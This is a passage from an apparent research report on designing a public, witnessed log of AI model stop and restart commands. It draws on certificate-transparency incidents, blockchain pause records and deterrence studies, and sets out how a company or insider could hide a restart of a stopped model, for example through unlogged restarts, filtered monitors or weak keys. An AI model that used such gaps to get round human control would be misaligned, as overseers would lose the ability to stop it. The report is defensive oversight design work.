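Such a record could help expose an unlogged restart, because it shows that a machine started, no matter who ordered the start. But Sparysh and Verteletskyi acknowledge that a device's owner can begin a new chain and present the device as new. A company could do the same with its servers.

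AGTP-LOG and PALA-1 are individual drafts, meaning the IETF has not adopted them. A draft is valid for at most six months, and the May 2026 version of AGTP-LOG expired on 27 November. Related proposals for agents' audit records have so far led to an exploratory IETF session but no working group, according to *No Decision Without a Record*.

### How close they come to a stop log

| Design | Public? | Witnessed? | Separate entries for stops and restarts? | Does a missing record block the action? |
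|---|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | No | No | No, but approvals and rejections have their own | No, the agent usually acts first |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | No | No | No | Yes, if the caller chooses to wait for the disk |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Only the hashes | A blockchain does a similar job | No | No |
| Oathpost | No | No | No | Yes, with the strict setting |
| AGTP-LOG | Yes | Left to a later version | Yes, for individual agents | Only for an agent's creation |
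| PALA-1 | No | Optional | For start-ups only | No |

SCITT is missing from the table because it is a general architecture, and each log built on it can settle these points differently.

No design in the table has all four properties. AGTP-LOG has the right kind of public entries but does not hold back a reinstatement until the entry exists. Oathpost can hold back an action, but its log is private. A stop log could combine the two designs and add witnesses without new cryptography.

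The default settings would need attention because they let actions proceed when logging fails, which suits stop commands but not restarts. People who build agents generally don't want a logging fault to interrupt the agent's work. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a program that records agents' runs, with an explicit rule that, by default, an error in the recorder never stops the agent. PALA-1 has the same rule, and the Flight Recorder lets actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable.

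Tracekit, another prototype that *No Decision Without a Record* summarises, sorts tools into classes that determine what happens when its signing service is unreachable. Tools in a closed class have to wait, while tools in an open class can run, and the service later adds a signed record of the gap. In a stop log, restarts would belong in the closed class and stops in the open one.

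## Measurements of working logs: how long detection takes

The prototypes record a command within milliseconds, but a record helps only once someone has read it, realised that something is wrong and acted. Incidents involving web certificate logs show how long this takes. The delay has four parts:

- Merge delay: the operator has the entry but has not yet published it.
- Reading interval: the entry is public, but the monitor has not yet fetched it.
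- Recognition: the monitor has the entry, but nobody who can tell that it is wrong has noticed.
- Response: somebody has noticed, but the false certificate still works, or the model is still running.

Strictly speaking, detection ends with recognition. Response belongs in the sum because a secretly restarted model keeps running until somebody stops it.

### Merge delay

Web logs have traditionally had a maximum merge delay of 24 hours. Some newer logs, including the Tuscolo logs, have cut it to 60 seconds. The Tuscolo logs run on software called Sunlight, which starts a new batch of submissions about every 200 milliseconds and signs a promise only after it has published the tree head that covers the entry. The entry is therefore already public when the submitter receives the promise, so with such a log the company could no longer use a promise to run model A before the restart was public.

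On 9 August 2026 one of the Tuscolo logs slowed down for about 30 minutes. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) traces the slowdown to a program that copies certificates into logs. The program had started sending to Tuscolo a day earlier, and submissions to this log rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. At 00:27 UTC a locking bug made the part of the software that publishes entries wait behind the part that receives them. Submissions took up to 80 seconds, and the log rejected most of them. An alarm reached an engineer at 00:28. The engineer blocked the program at 00:56, and the log recovered immediately.

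The log stayed within its 60-second limit even while some submissions took 80 seconds, because the limit starts when the log signs a promise to publish an entry, and Sunlight had not yet signed one for those submissions. A short merge delay therefore guarantees nothing to submitters whom the log turns away. The slowdown had little effect on readers, since they could still fetch every existing entry and the log lost nothing it had accepted. Valsorda notes that in older designs, this kind of slowdown made logs publish entries later than promised.

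In a stop log, the same fault might keep model A off for another half hour while the company resubmitted its restart command. The sender apparently wasn't trying to disrupt the log, which is a little worrying. Tuscolo already gives new certificates priority over copies of old ones, which reduced the overload at first. A stop log could likewise process commands signed by approved keys first.

The alarm went off because publishing had slowed. If the log had only rejected submissions, nobody would have received an automatic warning. Browser makers have begun to pay attention to such gaps. DeBlasio (2025) announced clearer expectations for how log operators detect and respond to incidents in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*.

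### The reading interval

A monitor that reads the log every hour finds a new entry within an hour, and after half an hour on average. The three cases below do not separate this wait from the time people took to recognise the problem. The wait is probably the easiest part of detection to shorten, at least for a stop log. A single Tuscolo log receives about 1.7 million submissions a day, at 20 a second. If a stop log had a hundred entries a day, almost any computer could fetch all the new ones every minute.

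### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up domain names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina CA, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission. With one of these certificates and its private key, an attacker who could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina CA. Fina CA said it made the certificates for internal testing. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused them and gives the full timeline.

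| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024, 11:07 | Fina CA issues the first certificate |
| 26 August 2025, 07:49 | Fina CA issues the twelfth |
| 1 September, 05:23 | Somebody posts about the certificates on Hacker News, a discussion forum |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its disclosure programme and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misjudges that too |
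| 3 September, 10:59 | A message on a public mailing list reaches the right team |
| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare alerts Fina CA and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina CA |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina CA revokes the last of them |

Fina CA issued the first certificate 561 days before the forum post. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because Fina CA revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and had revoked nine of the twelve before anyone complained. The other three had been valid for between six and about 100 days.

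The response took 73 hours from the time the matter became public. Cloudflare's team did not answer for the first 54, although two people had written to the company directly. Fina CA and Microsoft then needed less than a day. Operators of a stop log should therefore consider where a stranger's report will go and who will read it at a weekend.

Cloudflare operates both logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates, so it was unusually well placed to notice. It lists three failures of its own. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to an IP address. Cloudflare had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand. Because of that noise, it had not switched on alerts for all of its domains.

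The first of these failures could easily recur in a stop log. A monitor that searches for "model A" would miss a restart command that uses the model's internal code or lists only the machines. A stop log has so few entries that its monitor can raise an alert for every entry it cannot classify.

Detection also took some luck. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most of the programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 do not. If Fina CA had not logged the certificates, those programs would still have accepted them, and no one could have found them in the logs.

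### The registry hijacks of September 2026

A certificate authority usually issues a certificate for a domain to anyone who shows control of it, for example by changing its address records. In September 2026, attackers took over the registries for domains ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), changed those records, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) disclosed this on 6 October and found no fault with the certificate authorities, which had followed their usual checks.

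The security news site The Hacker News found twelve of the certificates in the logs (*Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates*, 2026). The intervals below run from a certificate's first appearance in a log to its revocation, so they include the time spent reading the log, recognizing the problem and responding.

| Certificates | First logged | Revoked | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
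| Two for .gh names | 22 September | 26 September | 3.6–3.7 days |
| One for a .sl name, from ZeroSSL | 25 September | 26 September | 34 hours |
| Five for .sl names, from Let's Encrypt | 25 September | 1 October | 6.6 days |
| Four for .as names | 27 September | 1 October | 4.6–4.7 days |

These intervals are far shorter than in the Fina case, but discovering some of the bad certificates did not quickly lead to action on the others. By 26 September somebody knew enough to have three certificates revoked. The attackers obtained the .as certificates a day later, and these stayed valid until 1 October, as did the other five for .sl. Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks "last week", so someone else may have noticed the first ones.

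A simple program could have flagged all twelve certificates by checking whether Google's own certificate authority had issued them. It had issued every other certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as in the records that The Hacker News reviewed, which go back to at least 10 September. The equivalent rule for a stop log would flag any restart signed with a key that has never been used to restart that model.

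Detection speed matters because most of the certificates in each hijack appeared within about 90 minutes, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. A monitor that checked hourly would have found the first certificate when the attackers were nearly finished, but still early enough to limit the use of the certificates.

The logs were most useful after the first alarm. Google searched them for other victims of the same attacks and found large global brands and popular online services. It blocked the certificates the attackers had obtained in Chrome and contacted the affected owners where it could. Google said it could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains*). The news site iTnews later counted 32 certificates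 by comparing the logs with Chrome's public list of blocked ones.

After the DigiNotar break-in of 2011, by contrast, nobody could list all the false certificates. A stop log would give investigators the same advantage Google had. If the company discovered that a thief had key K1, anyone could list every logged stop and restart that K1 had signed, and the company could check them against its diary in an afternoon.

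### eMudhra's guessable keys

A certificate authority's private key should be a random number more than a hundred digits long. On 30 April 2025, the Indian authority eMudhra created eight keys with values below 256, including one that was the number 4. Another authority, Sectigo, certified all eight the following month, so software that trusted Sectigo accepted them too.

Anyone could work out these keys from the public certificates. A public key of this type is the private number d multiplied by a fixed point G on a mathematical curve. Finding d from the public key is infeasible if d is huge, but if d is below 256, a program can compute 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the answer matches. Helme (2026) recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second, as described in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. An attacker with any of the six keys meant for websites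 could have forged a certificate for any site.

Nobody reported the problem for 535 days. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a researcher known as Wayne found it on 17 October 2026 while checking a public database of authorities' certificates. Wayne proved it by using each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". eMudhra said two independent audits had missed the flaw. Helme points out that the certificates pass every structural check, because a public key made from the number 4 is valid. The only way to find the flaw was to try small numbers, which takes at most 255 steps, and someone may have done so earlier without reporting it.

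Browser makers reacted much faster. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's announcement three days later, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

| Who acted | What they did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Blocked the certificates in Firefox | 17 October, 2 hours 53 minutes after the report |
| Google | Blocked the keys in Chrome | 17 October |
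| eMudhra | Revoked the certificates | 18 October, within 14 hours by its own account |
| Apple | Blocked them on its devices | 19 October |
| Microsoft | Blocked them | 20 October |

Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so the block applied to both eMudhra's certificates and the copies Sectigo had signed. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) adds that users did not have to update or restart the browser.

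Command-line tools and programming languages were slower because they often carry their own list of trusted authorities and do not check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Jackson's list of such programs in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) showed that two widely used ones, Node.js and Composer, still had no finished fix. Part of the internet was still exposed on 30 October, when Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) examined signs of attempted exploitation. Programs that nobody updates could keep trusting the certificates until they expire in 2040.

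Mozilla stopped trusting the eMudhra root certificate behind the eight keys, and Google said it would do the same in Chrome. About 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. Mozilla's *eMudhra* case file links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded securely. On 22 October, five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business, which had brought in 1% of its revenue. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the chairman blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny.

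Certificate Transparency gave limited protection here. Chrome accepts only logged certificates by default, and no website certificate from these eight issuers had ever appeared in the logs, so Chrome with its default settings cannot have trusted a forged one. But a forger could deceive a command-line tool without logging the certificate, so the lack of log entries doesn't rule out attacks on people using those tools.

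For a stop log, the eMudhra case is mainly a warning about key changes. If the company added a deputy's key with the value 4, the entry would have a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof, and every witness would countersign the tree head. Anyone who tried small numbers as the key could then stop or restart the model. A monitor should test each new key for known weaknesses during the waiting period, before the servers accept it. These tests take little compute, but they miss weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

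### How much monitors miss

In the Fina case, all twelve certificates were in public logs, but the monitor of one of the internet's largest companies sent no alert for any of them. Manual searches also miss entries. The Hacker News searched for a small set of Google and YouTube names and found twelve certificates, while iTnews found 32, because the rest belonged to names The Hacker News had not searched. A monitor likewise misses certificates for names that are not on its list.

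People also stop reading alerts. Cloudflare's monitoring service covers more than 650,000 customer domains, and for years it sent an email about every new certificate, including routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered. One customer switched the service off for all their sites and admitted, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The emails would have become more frequent, because the maximum lifetime of a certificate will fall to 47 days by 2029 and every renewal produces new log entries.

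Yang and Nakarikanti describe the remedy in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Whenever Cloudflare orders a certificate for a customer, it generates a new key pair and stores a hash of the public key before anything reaches a log. The monitor then hashes the public key in each new log entry and emails the customer only if that hash doesn't match a stored one.

This clearly reduces noise, but it does not show how many bad certificates the monitor still misses, and it does not help customers who ignore the remaining emails. Cloudflare sends alerts only by email for now, but plans to connect them to the services that page engineers at night.

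Letting the company run the same filter on a stop log would be dangerous, because a rule that ignores whatever the company issued would suppress the alert for a restart that an insider wants to hide. Regulators and customers need their own list of expected restarts, based on what the company has told them, and an alert for any entry not on it.

### Adding up the delay for a restart

Suppose the company logs a restart of model A on Tuesday at 22:00 and tells nobody. The official restart is due on Thursday at 15:00, so an outsider has 41 hours to catch the model running when it should be off.

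A regulator could use a log with a 60-second limit and read it every minute. A program compares each restart with the regulator's list and pages the official on duty, who has 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the same time OpenAI's responders have. The regulator then orders the company to stop the model within 90 minutes, the time Anthropic reportedly had in June 2026.

A regulator with a slow monitor relies on a log with a 24-hour limit. A clerk downloads it once a day, a committee reviews the entries once a week, and the response takes three days, about as long as in the Fina case.

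| Part | Fast monitor, at most | Slow monitor, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Merge delay | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Reading interval | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Recognition | 30 minutes | 7 days |
| Response | 90 minutes | 3 days |
| Total | 2 hours 2 minutes | 12 days |

The fast regulator shuts the model down again just after midnight. The slow one does not act until the Sunday of the following week. By then model A has been officially back in operation for ten days, so there is nothing left to stop. The log entry is still evidence, and a fine might follow.

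Two changes to the rules would shorten these totals. If the servers follow log-then-act for restarts, the totals no longer include the merge delay. If the regulator has a key that can stop the model, the response time falls from 90 minutes to seconds, and the fast total falls to about half an hour.

Better technology alone would save the slow regulator little time. Cutting the log's delay to 60 seconds would save one day out of twelve, and reading the log every minute would save another. Replacing the weekly committee with a program and an official on call would save almost seven days.

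### Why recognition takes longest

The cases support the same conclusion more strongly. For eMudhra, recognition took 535 days, and the four big software makers needed three more to respond. For Fina CA, recognition took 561 days and response took three, counting from the first certificate. Even counting from the last certificate, recognition took six of the nine days. A day of merge delay would have added little to any of these totals. It could have mattered more in the hijacks, where one certificate lasted only 34 hours, but nobody can separate recognition from response in those cases.

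Three incidents are a small and unusual sample. A site owner who notices a strange certificate and has it revoked within hours does not make the news, so the typical delay may be much shorter. But the sample also leaves out abuses that nobody has found, whose delays cannot be measured. The cases are better evidence that recognition can fail for a year and a half than of how often this happens.

Outsiders gave the first public warning in both cases. In the Fina case it came from a forum post, after the company whose address was on the certificates had missed them. In the eMudhra case it came from a researcher with no official role, after eMudhra's auditors had missed the problem. Neither outsider could have checked a log that only a regulator could read, which is an argument for publishing stop entries even if most people never look at them.

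### What carries over to AI stops

Stops and restarts would be far rarer than certificates, which would avoid the problem that overwhelmed Cloudflare. But an alarm that should sound only twice a year could be broken for months before anyone noticed. At Tuscolo, an engineer had to handle the incident alone at night because Valsorda's phone had run out of battery. Test restarts, like those for power monitors but at unannounced times, would show a regulator how long its own staff take to react.

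Responding to an AI restart could be slower or faster than responding to a problem on the web. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's keys within hours because they control the browsers and did not need eMudhra's help. A regulator without a stop key needs the company to switch the model off, and the company is the party that restarted it. But a hosted model runs on one company's servers, so stopping it would not require updating many forgotten programs.

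Site owners know which certificates are genuine, and this knowledge is the hardest part to carry over to stop and restart commands. If someone signs a stop with a stolen key, the key's rightful holder knows that the command isn't genuine. A regulator can recognise a quiet restart about as quickly if the company must announce restarts in advance, because any restart logged without an announcement is then wrong.

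A faster log would not expose an improper stop any sooner. The people who can tell that the stated reason is a pretext work inside the company or the ministry, so outsiders can recognize the stop as improper only after a leak, a court order or the publication of the committed reason.

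## Public pause and resume records on blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep and update together. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, often hold or move money, and many can be paused in case a thief finds a flaw. The ledger records each pause and restart as a transaction, so anyone can see when it happened and which account gave the order.

### How a pause enters the record

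OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes ready-made code for smart contracts, offers a widely used pause switch called Pausable. It works in four steps:

1. An account with the right to pause sends a transaction that calls the pause function.
2. The function checks that the contract is running and sets a variable, `_paused`, to true.
3. It emits a public entry, "Paused", with the account's address.
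4. From then on, every function that the developer has marked `whenNotPaused` refuses to run.

Resuming works the same way and leaves an entry called "Unpaused". Steps 2 and 3 belong to one transaction, so either both happen or neither does. A smart contract therefore doesn't need rules about whether to log or act first, as a log of AI stops does. A developer could leave out the entry, but the change to the variable would still be on the ledger.

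A blockchain can also record transfers of the right to pause a contract, which are equivalent to key changes. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a contract from Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, emits a "PauserChanged" event with the new holder's address.

A "Paused" entry gives an address but not the name, reason or scope that a stop log would need. The scope depends on which functions the developer marked, and OpenZeppelin warns that adding Pausable to a contract does nothing until the developer marks some. A contract's status could therefore be "paused" while an unmarked function still pays out money.

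Blockchains keep a precise and lasting record of pauses and resumptions. *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (2026) uses the ledger to show that the trading service Dexible paused a contract at 04:59:23 UTC on 17 February 2023, before the public alert, and that the contract was still paused 30 days later. For an old contract of another service, Multichain, however, the researchers could not establish whether anyone had closed the affected function.

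### Who can pause, and how fast they do it

*End-user Comprehension of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (2024) examined 78 leading token contracts and found a pause function in 15. An automated search of the code missed three of these and wrongly flagged three other contracts, so a pause function can be hard to find even when the code is public. Pause functions were more common among services that thieves had attacked. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such attacks, found them in 87 of 183 attacked services.

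In the largest study, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) identified 601 thefts and similar incidents in which a pause or freeze could have helped, and found that in 130 of these, somebody used one. For 52 well-documented cases, they recorded who had the power to act.

| Who could act | Cases | Median time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
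| A fixed set of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success rate for votes is misleading because, in at least two of the five cases, someone other than the voters had already frozen the money and the vote decided what to do with it.

The times look much shorter than those in *SoK*, where only 51 of the 87 services with a pause function used it within 48 hours and only one did so within the first hour. Operators may have become faster since 2022, but Elem and Talmon chose cases in which somebody intervened, and they count from the first credible alert, which can come long after the attack begins. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. When they group the same 52 cases by how much the intervention stopped, the medians are 90 and 114 minutes, although key holders with a median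 of 30 minutes handled almost three quarters of the cases.

Many contracts require several people to sign a pause. This makes abuse harder, but *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (2023) points out that needing several signatures slows the response and that thieves have obtained several signers' keys before. The lending service Radiant Capital lost $50 million this way in October 2024, in an attack that used compromised signing devices and began at 15:46 UTC. Its council had paused the service on three blockchains by 17:40 and removed the compromised signers by 22:10, more than four hours later.

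The length of pauses is less well studied, although anyone could calculate it from the ledger. An administrator, or a thief with the administrator's key, could keep a contract paused indefinitely. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a pause that ends automatically after a deadline and that nobody can repeat for some time afterwards. This waiting period would also hinder a stop authority that issues a new stop as soon as an AI model returns, but it would leave the model without a stop control during that time, when a real fault might appear.

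### Sui, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. ITC.ua gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:50 | The attack begins |
| 10:40 | Monitoring systems detect an anomaly |
| 10:57:47 | Cetus shuts its main trading pools |
| 11:20 | Cetus disables all the affected contracts |
| 12:50 | Validators begin refusing the attacker's transactions |

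Validators are the computers that approve transactions on Sui. Once validators with more than a third of the voting power refused transactions from the attacker's accounts, about $162 million was stuck there. The attacker had already moved about $60 million to another blockchain.

Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that the validators did this by changing a configuration file on their own machines, without a vote. They did not use a smart contract, which may be why the timing of their action is less certain. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* agrees with ITC.ua that Cetus shut its pools within half an hour, but puts the start of the validators' action about an hour earlier than ITC.ua does.

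The process for recovering the money was more formal. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes a public vote on whether to move the frozen funds without the attacker's signature. A smart contract counted the votes, nobody could change a vote after casting it, and the foundation excluded its own stake from the vote. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money went to an account that requires four of six keys, and Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm hold two each.

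### Balancer and Berachain, November 2025

Balancer is a trading service with contracts on several blockchains. An attack on it began at about 07:40 UTC on 3 November 2025, according to OpenZeppelin (2025). Emergency controls run by the security firm Hypernative triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later Balancer had frozen every version 6 pool it could (details in Rekt's *Balancer*).

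Balancer could not freeze the version 5 pools because its right to pause them had expired. It had limited that right to a fixed period so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with that power. AMBCrypto puts the total theft at $121.1 million, of which Balancer and others protected or recovered $45.7 million. Elem and Talmon recommend that such a right expire only after specific security checks. For AI, setting an expiry date on each stop seems safer than setting one on the power to stop.

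Validators of Berachain, a separate blockchain, halted the entire chain when about $12 million was at risk in an exchange built on a copy of Balancer's code. In The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025), a founder admitted that people could see the decision as "contentious". The chain was still down more than 18 hours after that report. Many validators had installed the corrected software, but *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025), also from The Block, explains that the foundation was waiting for the companies that connect users to the chain. The trading bot operator who held the money had offered to return it, and crypto.news reports that Berachain recovered the full amount.

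A halted blockchain cannot record its own halt. The ledger shows a gap between two blocks, but the public learned from posts on X who had stopped the chain and why. A log of AI stops should therefore not depend on the system being stopped.

### Kelp and Arbitrum, April 2026

On 18 April 2026 an attacker drained tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service on Ethereum. Kelp's key holders paused its main contracts 46 minutes later, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The Defiant reports that the pause blocked two further attempts, at 18:26 and 18:28 UTC. BlockSec values one of them at about $95 million.

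Some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. More than two days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, froze 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that, in a single operation, the council changed a core contract so that it could act as the attacker's account, moved the money, and changed the contract back. Comparing the contract before and after would show no difference, but the transactions are still on the ledger.

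The council's announcement dates the freeze to 11:26 pm on 21 April, US Eastern time. That must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared earlier that day, at 12:26 am. Readers don't have to rely on the announcement, because the transaction has its own timestamp.

Undoing the freeze was far slower. Token holders supported releasing the money with 90.96% of the vote, but Bankless calculated that further votes and waiting periods would take another 35 days. A US court had meanwhile restricted the transfer on behalf of people with unpaid judgments against North Korea, who linked the country to the theft. yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that a judge later let the transfer go ahead on condition that the restriction still applied to the money after it moved.

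### Did being visible change what people did?

People noticed and debated the interventions on Sui, Berachain and Arbitrum almost at once, but the debates did not reverse any of them. On Berachain, most of the prominent reactions were favourable. On Arbitrum's forum, several people who approved of the freeze asked the council to publish rules for when it may act. Elem and Talmon used a program to score the tone of 271 posts about emergency measures, and the average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1. They read this as a tendency to accept such measures, but a score so close to zero looks more like no clear opinion.

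Public scrutiny had its clearest effect before a change was made. Soon after the freeze on Sui, the developer Mysten Labs proposed code that would have let a recovery transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the proposal within hours of a backlash. Validators later approved an upgrade that did much the same thing, but only for two named transactions and after a vote. The objections changed the procedure more than the result, and people had found the proposal on a public code-sharing site rather than on the blockchain. The episode supports a public waiting period for key changes.

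Operators seem to care how such powers look. After the Balancer attack, a group of key holders at another service, StakeWise, used a special power to recover $20.7 million of stolen tokens. The team then began a vote to give up that power. The freeze may have hurt Sui, since a leading figure at the lending service Aave wrote that Aave would never operate on Sui.

According to *CRPWarner* (2024), the dishonest developers of a token called SQUID made themselves the only people who could sell it, and more than 40,000 investors were left with worthless tokens when the price fell from about $3,000 to zero. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) describes another token, Connective, whose creator could turn off trading for everyone else. The switch was in public code, but few buyers read code, and *Hyperion* (2024) found services whose websites did not mention that the owner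 could pause them. A stop log also needs monitors, because few people will read the log themselves.

None of this shows whether visibility deters abuse. Every pause on a public blockchain is visible, so there are no secret pauses for comparison, and the owners of scam tokens may have expected to disappear before anyone could punish them.

Attackers can read the ledger too, but there is little evidence that seeing a pause helped them. Kelp's attacker tried twice more after the pause. The operators of another blockchain, Sonic, froze an account linked to the Balancer theft within two hours. The freeze stopped the account from sending money but not from signing permission for a different account to collect it, and the thief got away with 78.5% of the funds. The thief might have learned of the freeze from the ledger or just from a failed transfer. Balancer's expired pause rights are a bigger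 worry, because anyone who read the code could tell in advance which pools nobody could pause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A paused smart contract stays paused because the computers that run the blockchain all check the same public variable. Someone could run a copy of the contract's code on a laptop, but the copy could not move the money, which exists only as entries on the ledger. By contrast, a copy of an AI model on an unmonitored machine works as well as the original.

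The blockchain cases are therefore useful evidence about logged stops and restarts, such as how quickly people notice them and how they respond. They provide very little evidence about unlogged restarts. The closest parallel is on Sui, where validators changed files on their own machines and accounts differ on the exact time.

An AI company could put the stop switch for model A in a smart contract and program its servers to check it before they answer a request. Everyone could then see whether the switch was on, but the company could remove this check as easily as it could remove the check for logged restarts.

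## Experiments and field studies: does being logged deter abuse?

Experiments in hospitals, town halls and police forces compare people under different degrees of scrutiny, which the blockchain cases do not. None of the experiments involved stopping an AI system. Most studied individuals, so they are a better guide to how an official with a stop key might behave than to how a company would.

### When a quiet restart pays

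Economists often treat wrongdoing as a calculation, following work that Gary Becker published in 1968. An abuser holds back if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the cost of the penalty and G is the gain. Only the abuser's own estimates matter, so a log deters nobody who believes that no one reads it.

A company gains more from a secret restart the longer the restart stays hidden. If the company earns g a day and the restart lasts T days, the condition becomes p × F > g × T.

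Suppose the company can earn $200,000 a day by running model A for a few large customers, and the penalty is $3 million. Over the 41 hours before Thursday's official restart, it would earn about $342,000. If it leaves the restart out of the log and outsiders have a 5% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $150,000, so the restart is profitable. If the restart is in a log that a regulator reads, and the chance of being caught is 90%, the expected penalty rises to $2.7 million, which is more than the company would earn.

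A fixed penalty no longer deters a hidden restart if the stop lasts long enough. Even with a 90% chance of detection, a restart that stays hidden for more than 13.5 days earns more than the expected penalty. Charging the penalty for each hidden day solves this, because the expected penalty then grows with the earnings. The daily penalty has to exceed about $222,000 at a 90% chance of detection and $4 million at 5%.

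A longer detection delay also raises the penalty needed to deter the company. If the regulator is certain to discover the restart and end it after D days, the penalty has to exceed g × D. For the slow regulator who needs twelve days, any penalty above $2.4 million is enough. A delay of 535 days, as in the eMudhra case, would require more than $107 million. If the regulator instead has the same chance q of discovering the restart each day, the average delay is 1/q days and the penalty has to exceed g/q, however long the company planned to run the model.

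But unless its servers enforce logging, the company will choose to leave the restart out of the log and accept the 5% risk of a penalty. The daily "still stopped" statements might help by raising the penalty, F, since an officer who signs a false one could face prosecution. If that tripled F to $9 million, the expected penalty at 5% would be $450,000, and the 41-hour restart would no longer be profitable.

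### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers call someone who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught a covert adversary. Older security proofs usually assume either a semi-honest participant, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than they should, or a malicious one, who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2007) added the covert adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They had in mind companies and diplomats, among others, for whom exposure means embarrassment and bad press.

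Under their definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor ε if the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their main example, one party prepares an encrypted computation for another to run, and could cheat by preparing the wrong computation. The preparer must send two copies. The recipient opens one at random and runs the other, so a cheater who spoils one copy is caught half the time and ε is 1/2. With ten copies, of which the recipient opens nine, ε rises to 9/10. A cheater who isn't caught may learn everything the protocol was meant to protect.

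In the deterrence condition, ε replaces p and has the advantage of being a proven minimum. Aumann and Lindell measure ε against attempts to cheat rather than all runs, because an adversary who cheats in 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of them. Similarly, a company that secretly restarts a model once a year would pass nearly every inspection.

If a restart is in the log and regulators read every entry, ε could be close to 1. An unlogged restart happens outside the protocol, so the log's proofs set no minimum for ε. Random checks of a data centre's traffic could set one, but it would be low if the company hid only a little work.

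Aumann and Lindell assume that the fear of exposure restrains people. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

### A warning e-mail in a hospital

Staff at a large academic medical centre can open almost any patient's record but may do so only for their work. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees there whom monitoring software had flagged for opening a record improperly between January and July 2018. The hospital randomly chose 219 of them and e-mailed them the same night to say that it had identified the access and that the access violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no e-mail.

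| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The software logged both groups in the same way, yet 40% of the unwarned employees committed another violation. Of their 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as before. The warning deterred repeat violations, probably because it showed employees that someone was reading the log. It may also have taught some of them that the access was forbidden, which would not work on a company that already knows the rules.

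Nobody in either group faced discipline until the trial ended, so the warned employees were responding to the prospect of a penalty. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule once, so it did not test whether a warning deters a first offence. That is a serious limitation for a stop log, because a single abuse may be enough to cause serious harm.

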